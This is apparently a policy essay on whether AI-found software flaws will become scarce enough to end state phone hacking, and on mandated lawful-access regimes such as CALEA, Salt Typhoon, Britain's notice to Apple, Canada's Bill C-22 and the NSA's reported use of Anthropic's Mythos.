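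Faster repair alone can't bring the stock of flaws to zero. Even a maker that removed every old flaw each year would end the year with the 100 new ones. The maker also has to stop releasing new flaws, for example by having AI check each piece of code before it ships. Some companies are trying to do this. In June 2026 a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that their company was building AI into its development process to make code "more difficult to exploit than ever". The witness also warned that attackers would use AI to find new flaws in the meantime.

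Nobody knows *n* for any major program, because people count a flaw when they find it, often years after it was written. This year's doubling of public disclosures is therefore weak evidence for Green's first step. People are finding more flaws, but programmers may also be adding more.

The evidence on repairs is better, but it varies widely. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, while volunteers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Mozilla is the better guide to Green's forecast, which concerns "major pieces of software". However, Mozilla owns its code and was searching for the flaws itself.

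Green's confidence also comes from using the models. About two weeks before his forecast, he wrote in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that he had seen impressive progress over five months on problems he had set them, and no sign of a limit. He was discussing attacks on encryption methods, where he also found that models are even better at producing results that only look real, so people had to spend more time checking. The same problem slows software repair, though a software flaw is often easier to confirm than a mathematical result because a reviewer can run the attack and see whether it works.

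### One patch can break a chain

A remote attack on a modern phone usually needs a chain of exploits, each starting from the access the previous one gained. If Apple patches the flaw that lets an attacker out of the browser's sandbox, the exploits for the later steps are useless, even though the flaws they rely on are still there. So even a stock of 200 flaws might not be enough, although an agency needs only a few good ones.

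If makers have an independent 50 per cent chance of removing each flaw within a year, a single exploit has a 50 per cent chance of lasting the year, a chain of three has a 12.5 per cent chance, and a chain of five has about a 3 per cent chance. At the old removal rate of 10 per cent, the chain of five would have had a 59 per cent chance.

An agency with four interchangeable flaws for each of the three steps loses access only when all four at some step are gone. Its chance of still having a working chain after a year is about 82 per cent (0.9375^3), up from 12.5 per cent with one flaw per step. A large intelligence service may be able to afford that many spares, but a small spyware vendor probably can't. If flaws become scarce, police forces that buy from small vendors should therefore be affected long before the NSA is.

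For example, DarkSword, one of the two iPhone exploit kits that spread to criminals, used six flaws in two chains that started in the software that displays web pages and ended in the core of the operating system. Apple patched the flaws in stages, according to iVerify's account in The Hacker News (2026). If the chains shared a flaw, one patch could have broken both, but attackers with a replacement for that flaw could have carried on.

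### Flaws that people find and don't report

The security researcher Hamid Kashfi estimates that for every AI-found bug that people report, about 20 go unreported. On that ratio, software makers may be fixing only a small share of the bugs AI finds, while the rest go to people with other uses for them.

Any estimate of unreported bugs is hard to check, and there are several innocent reasons for not reporting one. Companies that search their own code often fix what they find without publishing it. Many bugs are also useless to an attacker. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, one speaker says that large-scale automated testing produces huge numbers of crashes, and that the real work is finding out which are vulnerabilities. Bug hunters with an AI model can easily collect more suspicious results than they have time to investigate.

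Other unreported flaws are waiting for a patch. Krebs on Security (2013) describes two programmes that bought flaws from researchers, passed them to the makers and kept quiet until a fix was ready. Between 2010 and 2012 the programmes published 1,026 flaws, on average 187 days after buying them. At that pace they would have held about 175 unpublished flaws on a typical day, without intending to exploit any of them.

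The ratio is also a poor measure of how many different flaws there are. If 20 people with similar AI models all find the same flaw and keep it secret, one patch makes all 20 finds worthless. Kashfi's estimate counts against Green's forecast only if many of the withheld flaws are usable and the software makers' own searches miss them. That is possible for flaws found by a specialist vendor that knows phones well, but it seems less likely for those found by a hobbyist using the same model as the maker.

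### A gold rush before the shortage

Luna Tong, another researcher, accepts that flaws will become scarce but describes the present as a "gold rush" in bug discovery, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report. The Atlantic Council had predicted in May that AI would make it cheaper and quicker for spyware vendors to obtain zero-days. That seems to contradict Green's forecast, but both could come true, one after the other. AI would first expose many old flaws to anyone who looks, and attackers would benefit until software makers had fixed them.

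An agency that believed this might stockpile flaws before they became scarce, but stockpiling works poorly because makers keep finding the stored flaws too. At a removal rate of 50 per cent a year, an agency that stored 40 flaws today would have about ten left at the end of Green's two years, and probably few complete chains. It would do better to store flaws that several strong models had already missed.

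The gold rush could also last much longer than two years. Each new generation of models may find flaws that the previous one missed, so software that seemed secure in 2027 could turn out to have many flaws in 2028. Attackers would keep getting new flaws to exploit, but software makers, who often get the new models first, could also find those flaws and fix them.

### Software that nobody patches

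Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, made the best-known objection almost a year before Green's post. In September 2025 he told a Google conference in Washington that the theory of AI finding bugs and defenders patching them first has a problem: "we suck at patching" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). He accepted that Google and other big technology companies might fix their flaws quickly, but said that much other technology gets little or no maintenance. TechCentral.ie summarized his conclusion in its headline, *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025).

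The removal rate in the model is zero for an abandoned router, so AI doesn't reduce its stock of flaws but does let more people learn about them. Even a maker that wants to help may not be able to reach everyone. Microsoft, for example, struggles to estimate how many medical devices and banking machines it would need to reach, according to Katie Moussouris.

Green can concede nearly all of this, since his forecast is about major software. But the objection weakens his fourth step, in which agencies lose access. An intelligence service that wants a foreign ministry's files can go in through a neglected router or an old server, and it may find that easier than before. A detective who wants the messages on one suspect's new phone has fewer such openings. "Going dark" would then be mostly a police problem, at least at first, while the agencies with the largest hacking budgets kept much of their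 access.

### Code that AI writes

AI systems now write a great deal of software, and each new line can add a flaw. A Lawfare essay on AI and secure code concludes that experts no longer know whether AI writes code with more bugs than people do, fewer bugs, or new kinds of bugs. The total number of flaws could rise even if AI writes better code than people. If a company produces five times as much code with half as many flaws per line, it adds two and a half times as many flaws.

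Many of these programs may never have anyone to maintain them. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* considers a future in which people have AI write small programs on demand, and some stay in use long after their original purpose has passed. These programs could be full of security flaws, but a flaw in a program with a dozen users is worth little to a spy agency unless one of them is a target. A flaw in a popular phone is attractive because it gives an agency access to the phones of nearly everyone it might want to watch. An agency could use AI to look for a separate flaw in each target's unusual software, but it would have to start again for every target.

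AI can also check new code before release. Jack Cable, who worked on the US government's Secure by Design guidance, thinks this gives software makers an opportunity, because nearly all the flaws that advanced AI models find belong to familiar classes. According to AI Engineer (2026), he argues that protecting against a whole class also stops undiscovered flaws in it. In the model, such protections lower *n*, which faster patching cannot change. However, AI models may find mostly familiar kinds of flaw because those are the kinds they can detect.

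### Why phones may harden first

Police need exploits most for phones, and Green's forecast is also most likely to come true early for phones. A phone's operating system changes more slowly than the apps that run on it. Its engineers spend more of their effort on repairs and less on new features, so *n* is relatively low. Apple designs both the iPhone and its software, and can send a patch straight to every supported phone, but a flaw in a business program may remain unpatched for months while each customer's technicians test the fix.

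Apple has also made many of the remaining flaws harder to use. Its Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, guards against memory errors, in which data ends up where it doesn't belong. Schneier (2025) listed it in that month's security news in *Crypto-Gram*.

The phone gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to read or write there. In the example of the visitor's pass, this is like printing each box of the form in its own secret colour and giving the clerk a pen that works only on that colour. The clerk can still be handed a name that is too long, but the pen stops writing at the edge of the box. The protection works even if nobody has found the gap in the instructions, which is still there. On the phone, a wrong tag shuts the program down, and this leaves a trace that investigators may notice.

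The Hacker News reports that DarkSword failed against iPhone 17s with this protection and against phones in Lockdown Mode. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the kit's developers may have been aiming at the older phones most of their targets still had, and a better team could design an attack with the new protection in mind. The protection also doesn't prevent attacks that exploit mistakes in a program's logic, such as trusting a message it should have checked. And because it depends on the phone's hardware, Apple can't add it to old iPhones with an update, so it will spread only as people replace them.

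Phones still have exploitable flaws. In October 2026, Schneier on Security (2026) cited a report by the news site 404 Media about GrayKey, a phone-unlocking tool popular with American police. Its maker, Magnet Forensics, had found a way around an iPhone feature that restarts the phone after 72 hours without use to put it in a more secure state.

GrayKey requires physical access to the phone, however, and Green's forecast covers only remote attacks. Police who have seized a suspect's phone can keep it until a new technique becomes available. A spy agency that wants to read a diplomat's messages without the diplomat noticing can't seize the phone and wait. If remote flaws become rare while physical ones remain, police will keep more of their ability to collect evidence after an arrest than to monitor conversations before a crime.

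### The older dispute over sparse and dense flaws

Long before AI could find software flaws, security experts debated whether flaws are sparse enough to run out or so dense that fixing some makes little difference. Suppose a foreign spy agency secretly knows of one flaw in a program, and the program's maker fixes ten flaws chosen at random. If the program has 20 flaws, the agency has a 50 per cent chance of losing the one it knows. If the program has 20,000, the chance is 0.05 per cent.

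A government has more reason to disclose the software flaws it finds if it thinks flaws are sparse than if it thinks they are dense. In 2014 Dan Geer, then head of information security at the CIA-backed investment firm In-Q-Tel, proposed that the US government offer ten times any rival bid for flaws and publish everything it bought. The plan could work only if flaws were sparse, as Geer acknowledged. Otherwise the government would keep buying flaws without ever exhausting the supply.

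Frequent rediscovery is ambiguous evidence that flaws are sparse, because it also happens when everyone searches in the same place. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) used up to a decade of data on popular operating systems and applications, and found that how fast people discovered a program's flaws depended much less on the program's quality than on outside factors. New software had a "honeymoon" period before anyone found its first flaw, and the length of that period depended mainly on how familiar attackers were with the system. Reused old code was a major source of flaws.

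AI may shorten the honeymoon, because a model can read an unfamiliar program much faster than a person can learn it. One possible explanation for the current flood of vulnerability discoveries is that models are getting through decades of old code that nobody had the patience to study. If so, the flood should subside, and Green is right that the stock of old vulnerabilities is finite.

The objection that people keep writing new code is harder to dismiss. On a security mailing list, Payer (2014) argued that people were writing code faster than anyone could recheck all the software, so some vulnerabilities would always be left for attackers, though at a higher price. AI has since sped up both the writing and the checking. Which has sped up more probably differs by company, and vulnerabilities could become sparse in an operating system while staying dense in business software.

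In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier expects AI to write increasingly secure software, and the "endgame" to favour defenders over attackers when both use AI. A patch permanently removes a flaw from every device that installs it. The software's maker also needs to search its code only once to protect all its users, whereas each attacker has to pay for a separate search.

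Schneier gives no date for the endgame, and he is less optimistic about the years before it. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an earlier essay on Schneier on Security, warns that attacks could become too fast for anyone to handle, and that defenders can no longer count on having as much time to patch as they once did. Schneier's long-run view could therefore be correct even if agencies were still hacking phones fairly easily in August 2028.

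Agencies might also lose access even if software still has plenty of flaws. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) argues that AI will probably help defence more than offence because it is good at detection and bad at deception. Spies have to stay hidden for months, so an exploit that works but sets off an alarm is of little use to them. This would hinder police as well only if phones were good at detecting intrusions, and at present most owners of hacked phones never find out.

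### Measurements that could decide the matter

Phone makers could test Green's third step directly by repeating the same search. They would run one AI model over one version of an operating system with a fixed budget, remove the flaws it found, and run the search again. If three rounds found 50, 25 and 12 flaws, each round would have found about half of the remaining flaws, leaving only about a dozen. If the rounds found 50, 48 and 46, each would have found only about 4 per cent, leaving more than 1,100.

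The model has to stay the same throughout, since a better one would find more flaws even in nearly clean software. The test also can't count flaws that this model would never find. But it suits companies that want to repair their products, unlike comparing two independent searches, a method that resembles marking fish and putting them back. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) joked that a version of that method "works best if you have no interest in fixing the security flaws".

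Knowing the age of the flaws would also help. In the same discussion, readers said that nearly all the security patches they saw were for newly released code, but one of them pointed to research that found most flaws in older code. Software makers can settle this for their own products because they have records of when each line was written. If attackers' zero-days increasingly came from code less than a year old, the supply of old flaws would be nearly exhausted, and state hacking would then depend on how carefully companies check new code. If zero-days still came mostly from code written ten years ago, makers would have many old flaws left to find.

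Counts of zero-days used against fully updated phones are less reliable, because they fall both when attackers run out of flaws and when attackers get better at hiding. Brokers' prices would be a useful check. If detected attacks fell while brokers offered much more for phone exploits, that would suggest a real shortage, though a rich new buyer could also push prices up.

Only the agencies know how often they try to hack a device and fail because they have no working exploit. The FBI once greatly overstated how many phones it could not open, so outsiders have reason to want that number from someone other than the agencies. Germany already publishes a similar figure. Its police carried out a little over half of the hacking orders that courts issued in 2023. An order can lapse for many reasons, but that share should fall noticeably by 2028 if Green is right.

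## Access by legal mandate: wiretap systems and encryption orders

If Green is right, governments that can no longer hack phones will order companies to keep their customers' data readable. American telephone carriers have been subject to a similar law for three decades, and in 2024 the public learned that Chinese hackers had broken into the wiretap systems it requires.

### What CALEA requires and leaves out

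CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, requires carriers to be ready for wiretaps before anyone orders one. According to the text on the US government's govinfo site, a carrier must be able to isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them as they travel. It must also be able to supply details such as the numbers a customer dials. Police still need a court order or other legal authority for each tap, and a carrier employee has to help switch it on.

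CALEA, the US wiretap law, exempts "information services", which include electronic messaging. In 2005 the FCC, the US communications regulator, extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, but not to messaging apps. A carrier also has no duty to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. WhatsApp therefore did not break any wiretap law when it adopted end-to-end encryption.

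### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into several American carriers and might have reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed much of this on 13 November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also said the hackers had copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests".

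The two agencies did not say whether the hackers got a list of tapped numbers, or whether they could have started taps of their own. Such a list would be valuable to China even without any recordings, because it could show which Chinese agents the FBI was watching.

The White House counted nine affected carriers by the end of 2024. In August 2025 the FBI said the wider campaign had hit at least 200 American organisations, with victims in 80 countries. A federal board that investigates major breaches had begun to study the case, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, before they could report. China denies involvement.

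The hackers don't seem to have needed secret flaws. In August 2025, American and allied agencies said that the group was having considerable success with publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that they had not seen it use a zero-day. Rob Joyce had described state hacking similarly nine years earlier.

CALEA deserves only part of the blame for the breach. Carriers keep call records for their own business, and an intruder deep inside a telephone network may be able to listen to unencrypted calls whether or not a wiretap system exists. The law added equipment for singling out any customer, along with information about whom the government had singled out. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), by the anoni.net community, relays a finding cited by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that every CALEA-compliant telephone switch the NSA tested had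 a security flaw.

In Greece in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the intercept functions in Vodafone's switches to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, a technology the FBI had complained about for a decade. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but a new majority of commissioners withdrew the ruling that November.

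### Dual EC and Juniper

An earlier case involved hidden access that no law had openly required. Encryption depends on random numbers, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. Dual EC was a random number generator that the NSA helped design and that NIST, the US standards agency, approved in 2006.

The generator used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, linked by a secret number *d* (*P* = *d* × *Q*). Working out *d* from the two points is practically impossible, but whoever chooses the points can pick *d* first, calculate *P* from it, and keep *d* as a key for predicting the generator's output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planned this weakness, and NIST withdrew its support for the generator the next year. Monteiro says only that commentators suspected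 the NSA's role, and the public evidence doesn't establish more than that.

Juniper Networks built Dual EC into its firewalls with its own value for *Q*. In 2012 an intruder replaced that value in the company's code, allowing anyone who knew the matching *d* to decrypt private traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. It later told members of Congress that a national government was responsible, without naming one, and Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the investigation suspected a Chinese group.

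The Juniper episode is good evidence that outsiders can take over a design with room for a hidden key. But nobody has shown that the NSA, or anyone else, knew the *d* that matched Juniper's original *Q*, so the episode does not prove that the outsiders took the key from an American agency.

### Britain's orders to Apple

Under section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice". The notice can require changes to a service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers (Schneier, 2026, *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*). These changes can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The notice only ensures that the company can hand over data, and investigators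 need separate authority to obtain any.

In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Apple had received a secret encryption notice from the British government. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data, including phone backups and photographs. When the setting is on, Apple has no key to that data. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain that month. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) thinks the withdrawal effectively complied with the notice.

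For British customers that is probably right, because Apple can now comply with a warrant for their backups. But the press had described a demand that also covered customers in other countries, and withdrawing a setting in Britain gives no access to those customers' backups. People outside Britain could still turn the setting on as of 21 November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

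The American government objected on behalf of those customers. Donald Trump compared the demand to something one hears about China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. Monteiro cites news accounts that the new order covered only British citizens' data. The Financial Times also quoted British sources saying that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to back down. Washington may therefore have objected more to foreign access to American data than to mandated access itself.

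Apple had challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about state surveillance. The tribunal dismissed that claim after "a change of circumstances", and Apple brought another in July 2026, according to the three judges on the case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty have also brought a claim.

The government argued that merely confirming the notice's existence would damage national security. On 19 November the judges rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They said anybody with "even a passing interest" already knew (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They have not published what the notice says or decided whether it is lawful. Both sides expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

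Secrecy had also limited scrutiny in Washington. Two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general about its challenge but had barred the company from discussing the matter further with Congress.

The European Court of Human Rights' ruling in *Podchasov v. Russia* may help Apple. The court held that Russia could not make providers maintain the ability to decrypt, because this would affect the safety of every user. Britain still belongs to the convention that the court enforces. However, Monteiro cites a commentator who thinks the judgment may still allow a method that doesn't weaken everyone's security.

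### Canada's lawful access bill

Canada's Bill C-22 would let the government require communications providers to build surveillance capabilities and keep metadata. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June 2026, with detailed committee review capped at 30 minutes, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026). The Senate passed an amended version by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December, so the bill has gone back to the Commons and is not yet law.

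On the last day, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to ensure that the part of the bill on technical capabilities could never compel a provider to decrypt information or weaken end-to-end encryption. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, reports that a senator who supported the bill called the amendment both an erosion of police powers and unnecessary. Asked whether it could be both, he said he believed it could. The amendment lost by 49 votes to 13.

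Geist, a law professor and persistent critic of the bill, also answers a senator who asked why Canada should demand less of Apple, Meta and Signal than the United States does. C-22's decryption clause follows CALEA's, but the bill also covers messaging services, which CALEA doesn't. A clause that works like the American one would require little of a service that never holds the keys. The worry is that the government could use the bill's other powers to make such a service change its design. Signal has said it would leave Canada before making such a change.

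The government says the bill requires no backdoors. The Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, must approve ministerial orders, and a provider may refuse a requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability", meaning one that affects many users. Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) points out that the bill's definition excludes risks that relate only to people subject to a warrant. The government might therefore argue that a method for weakening one suspect's app doesn't count as systemic, even if the provider could later use the same method on anyone.

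Senators also added a rule that every obligation imposed by regulation or ministerial order must be necessary and proportionate. The government opposed it, and the Commons may remove it.

### The European Union's roadmap

The European Union has been more cautious. In 2025 the European Commission announced a "technology roadmap" for reading encrypted data in criminal investigations. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission gave no sign that it would propose a law to break encryption.

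The European Commission's *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption*, dated 26 June 2025, sets the terms for a panel of up to 15 people to list ways of accessing encrypted data, test each against fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and recommend those that pass. The possible tools include access through providers and "remote data collection", which could mean hacking. The Commission planned to finish in the second quarter of 2026, but its public page on encryption describes the roadmap as future work and does not show whether the panel met the deadline.

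Computer security specialists doubt that anything can pass the test. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, repeated a colleague's description of the project as a plan for "a square that is also round".

A separate EU proposal against child sexual abuse, often called Chat Control, originally included scanning encrypted messages. Negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), and their next talks are due on 8 December.

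| | Who is covered | Messages the provider cannot read | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CALEA | Telephone and broadband carriers | No duty to decrypt | In force |
| UK: capability notice | Any company given one | May have to remove encryption it applied | Apple's challenge awaits a full hearing |
| Canada: C-22 | Communications providers, including messaging services | Disputed | Back in the House of Commons |
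| EU: roadmap | Nobody yet | No law proposed | Expert group set up in 2025 |

### What officials say for mandated access

Officials compare messages to other private things that police can search with a judge's approval. After the tribunal's ruling, a British government spokesperson said the online world was no different from a criminal's home, parcels or car. The spokesperson added that the government never gets direct access to a company's systems, and that elected governments and judges should make these decisions, not technology companies.

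The point about democracy is a strong one, because Apple decided on its own what the police of every country could obtain from iCloud. But Parliament could hardly debate the order, because ministers refused to admit it existed.

The comparison with a house is weaker, because a locksmith can open one suspect's door without changing anyone else's locks, but a provider that must be able to read any customer's messages has to design the service that way for all of them.

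In briefing notes for the public safety minister, Canadian officials complain that investigators are using decades-old tools against skilled criminals and foreign states. They also relay the view of Canada's signals intelligence agency that standard arrangements would be more secure than today's improvised ones. A badly improvised system can be less secure than a standard one. But CALEA's arrangements were standard, and a standard system used by many carriers gives intruders a reason to study it.

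Mandated access also has two advantages over hacking that officials seldom mention. Small police forces that can't afford an exploit can use it, and it doesn't require anyone to keep a flaw secret from the software's maker.

### The security case against it

Opponents reply that mandated access creates a way into everybody's messages and makes their security depend on a few keys, systems and employees. An intruder who takes over the access system may get anybody's messages, rather than just those of one person whose phone was hacked. A company that builds such a system for Britain will also find it harder to refuse other governments. The most careful criminals can move to software whose developers ignore the order.

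Salt Typhoon supports the central point, though it involved telephone intercepts rather than a store of encryption keys. It shows that a foreign intelligence service will target lawful access systems and that large companies may fail to keep it out. It also shows the value of end-to-end encryption that the carrier cannot decrypt, since breaking into the carrier alone does not let an attacker read the messages.

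Researchers have tried to design safer forms of access. Monteiro describes a proposal by the computer scientist Stefan Savage in which each phone would store its own unlocking code. Police would have to hold the phone for a set period and get the manufacturer's help, and the phone would notify its owner of the attempt. These requirements would rule out secret mass surveillance from a distance.

Savage compared the risk of keeping an unlocking key to the risk of keeping the keys that manufacturers already use to sign software updates. Green objected that a company signs updates perhaps once a month but would have to unlock phones constantly. If police sent in 5,000 phones a year (an invented figure), staff would use the unlocking key about 20 times each working day, and more people would need access to it. Savage suggested requiring several people to approve each use. He and other supporters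 of this research agree that no scheme is ready for billions of phones.

AI could strengthen the security case against mandated access if it does remove most flaws. Adding one way into a phone that already has 200 raises the total by half a per cent, but if repairs had cut the number to four, it would raise the total by a quarter. The ways in would not be equally dangerous, but as software improves, a larger share of the remaining risk would come from access that the law forbids the company to remove.

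### Is security a sufficient objection?

Monteiro opposes relying on this security argument alone, though he does not endorse any scheme for access. He argues that if privacy means only security, its defenders will have no argument left once somebody invents a safe enough scheme.

He also imagines a law that makes every phone store an unlocking code, as Savage proposed, but bans police from buying hacking tools. The codes would make phones less safe, but the ban would make them safer by taking money out of a market that rewards people for keeping flaws secret. The ban's effect might be larger. If so, anyone who cared only about security would have to call the law a gain for privacy, even though every phone would contain a means of access for the state.

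As Monteiro concedes, nobody can measure the two effects well enough to know which would be larger, but his argument doesn't depend on the answer. He shows that many people would object to such a law for reasons unrelated to the number of break-ins.

In 2021, Apple planned to check photographs for known child abuse images on people's own phones before the photographs reached iCloud. Leading critics pointed out security problems, but Monteiro thinks their deepest complaint was that the check would search everyone's device without suspicion.

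His argument most challenges opponents of mandates who accept police hacking, such as Bellovin and colleagues. Stolen exploits endanger everyone too, so deciding between hacking and a mandate on security grounds alone would require comparing their risks, which nobody has managed to do.

AI adds a difficulty that Monteiro does not discuss. If Green is right, opponents will no longer be able to offer hacking as the alternative, and will have to say openly that some evidence should stay out of reach even when a judge has approved the search. Monteiro leaves it to others to develop an account of privacy that could support this position.

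### Are governments reacting to lost exploits?

In the official arguments for access described here, Britain, Canada and the European Commission cite encryption, terrorism, child abuse, organised crime and outdated tools as reasons for new powers, but not AI-driven patching or a shortage of exploits.

The timing is another reason not to treat these measures as confirmation of Green's forecast. Britain's first notice, its reported second notice and the EU's roadmap all date from 2025, before Mythos. Canada's House of Commons passed C-22 two months before Green published.

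The US Congress may vote in the second week of December on a defence bill that could include the STOP CSAM Act, whose stated purpose is to fight child sexual abuse material. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, calls the act a threat to everyone who uses encrypted messaging.

In Canada, an opponent brought up AI. A Citizen Lab researcher argued in October that AI-driven attacks had changed the threat since June and that officials were wrong to assume companies could weaken their protections safely.

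The officials' silence does not prove Green wrong either, because an agency that announced it could no longer hack the latest phones would be telling its targets which phones to use. His forecast also runs until August 2028, and the political reaction might come even later.

The EU would be a much better test of Green's prediction than another British notice, because the EU's roadmap still leaves room for technical tools instead of an order to providers. If European police reported that those tools had stopped working on patched phones, and the Commission then proposed a duty to keep messages readable, that sequence would match the prediction.

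### Hidden and open backdoors under AI review

AI review could make covert access harder to keep. A model can compare two versions of a program and flag an unexplained change to a number in the encryption code. That kind of check might have exposed the Juniper intrusion in less than three years. If a backdoor is disguised as an ordinary programming mistake, the maker may patch it without ever learning that it was deliberate.

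Dual EC shows the limits of reviewing code. A reviewer could see that whoever chose *P* and *Q* might hold a secret key, but could not tell from the code whether anyone did. People warned of this possibility in 2007, but Juniper's firewalls used the generator for years afterwards. Some access leaves nothing suspicious in the software that outsiders can inspect, because it runs on a company's servers or arrives in an update sent to one person.

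If a government notice required a company to alter its app and keep the change secret, researchers using AI to review the app might still spot the change, which could embarrass the government.

Access that the law requires would stay in place even after reviewers found it. AI could make the access system safer by helping a company fix mistakes and notice strange requests, but an intruder with a stolen password could still use the system as designed. In Apple's case there may be no flaw to find, because British customers lost a setting and Apple now holds keys it did not hold before.

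## The NSA and the first look at AI-found weaknesses

A government that learns of a weakness before everyone else may be able to read protected messages without ordering any company to keep them readable. In 2026 the NSA reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview when few others had access to it, and American AI companies told the government about weaknesses in common encryption before the public knew of them. By December the agency was considering rules that would guarantee that it sees such findings first.

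### Mythos inside the NSA

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, twelve days after Anthropic announced Mythos, that the NSA was using the model, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had been trying to cut Anthropic off since February. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. The department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label more typical for companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court and lost in September.

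What the NSA did with Mythos is much less certain. Axios relied on two unnamed sources and could not establish the purpose, though it noted that other organisations mostly used the model to search their own systems for flaws. Reuters repeated the report in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it.

In June the Financial Times cited two people who said Anthropic had placed six employees inside the NSA to deploy Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to a Taiwanese summary, TechNews' *英媒：Anthropic 告五角大廈卻替美國安局部署網攻 AI* (2026). This is plausible, since breaking into foreign networks is part of the agency's job. But "offensive cyber operations" could mean anything from searching for flaws to sorting stolen files.

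Later that month, a US official described a defensive use of Mythos, which had found flaws in classified government systems during a test in which the testers played the attackers (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). At about the same time, parts of the NSA lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

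### What an early look is worth

The NSA helps protect America's classified and military networks and breaks into foreign ones. Suppose an American base and a foreign ministry use the same firewall, and the NSA learns of a flaw in it 60 days before the maker can release a patch. The NSA can protect the base immediately, perhaps by moving its traffic to other equipment, and spend the 60 days copying the ministry's files. If it was already exploiting the flaw, the early notice also gives it time to look for another way in before the patch ends its access.

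A hospital with the same firewall would gain only the chance to protect itself. The NSA gains in all these ways, and it has more time to spy if everybody else has to wait longer, so it has a reason to favour delay that the hospital does not.

Flaws that the NSA finds with Mythos should go through the VEP, but that process probably does not cover the discoveries about the mathematics of encryption that caused alarm in late 2026.

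### A weakness that one patch cannot fix

Before two devices can exchange secrets, they have to agree on a key, usually over a connection that others can watch. Public-key cryptography makes this possible with a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a similar problem involving points on a curve.

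A program's maker can patch a flaw in its code. But if somebody finds a much faster way to reverse the calculation behind a cryptographic method, every program that uses the method becomes weaker, including programs without flaws. Their makers have to replace the method, and two devices can use the new one only when both support it.

Many organisations had already begun to replace RSA and elliptic curves, because a large enough quantum computer would defeat both. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematics. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA wants operators to find every place where they use public-key methods, modernise the systems that issue digital certificates, and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update.

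| Who | What has to change | Target |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google and Cloudflare | Their own systems | 2029 |
| US government | Encryption keys in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US government | Digital signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
| US government | Remaining systems | 2035 |

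The government's last three dates come from a June 2026 executive order, as *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes it. Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal migration, which may be a simplification.

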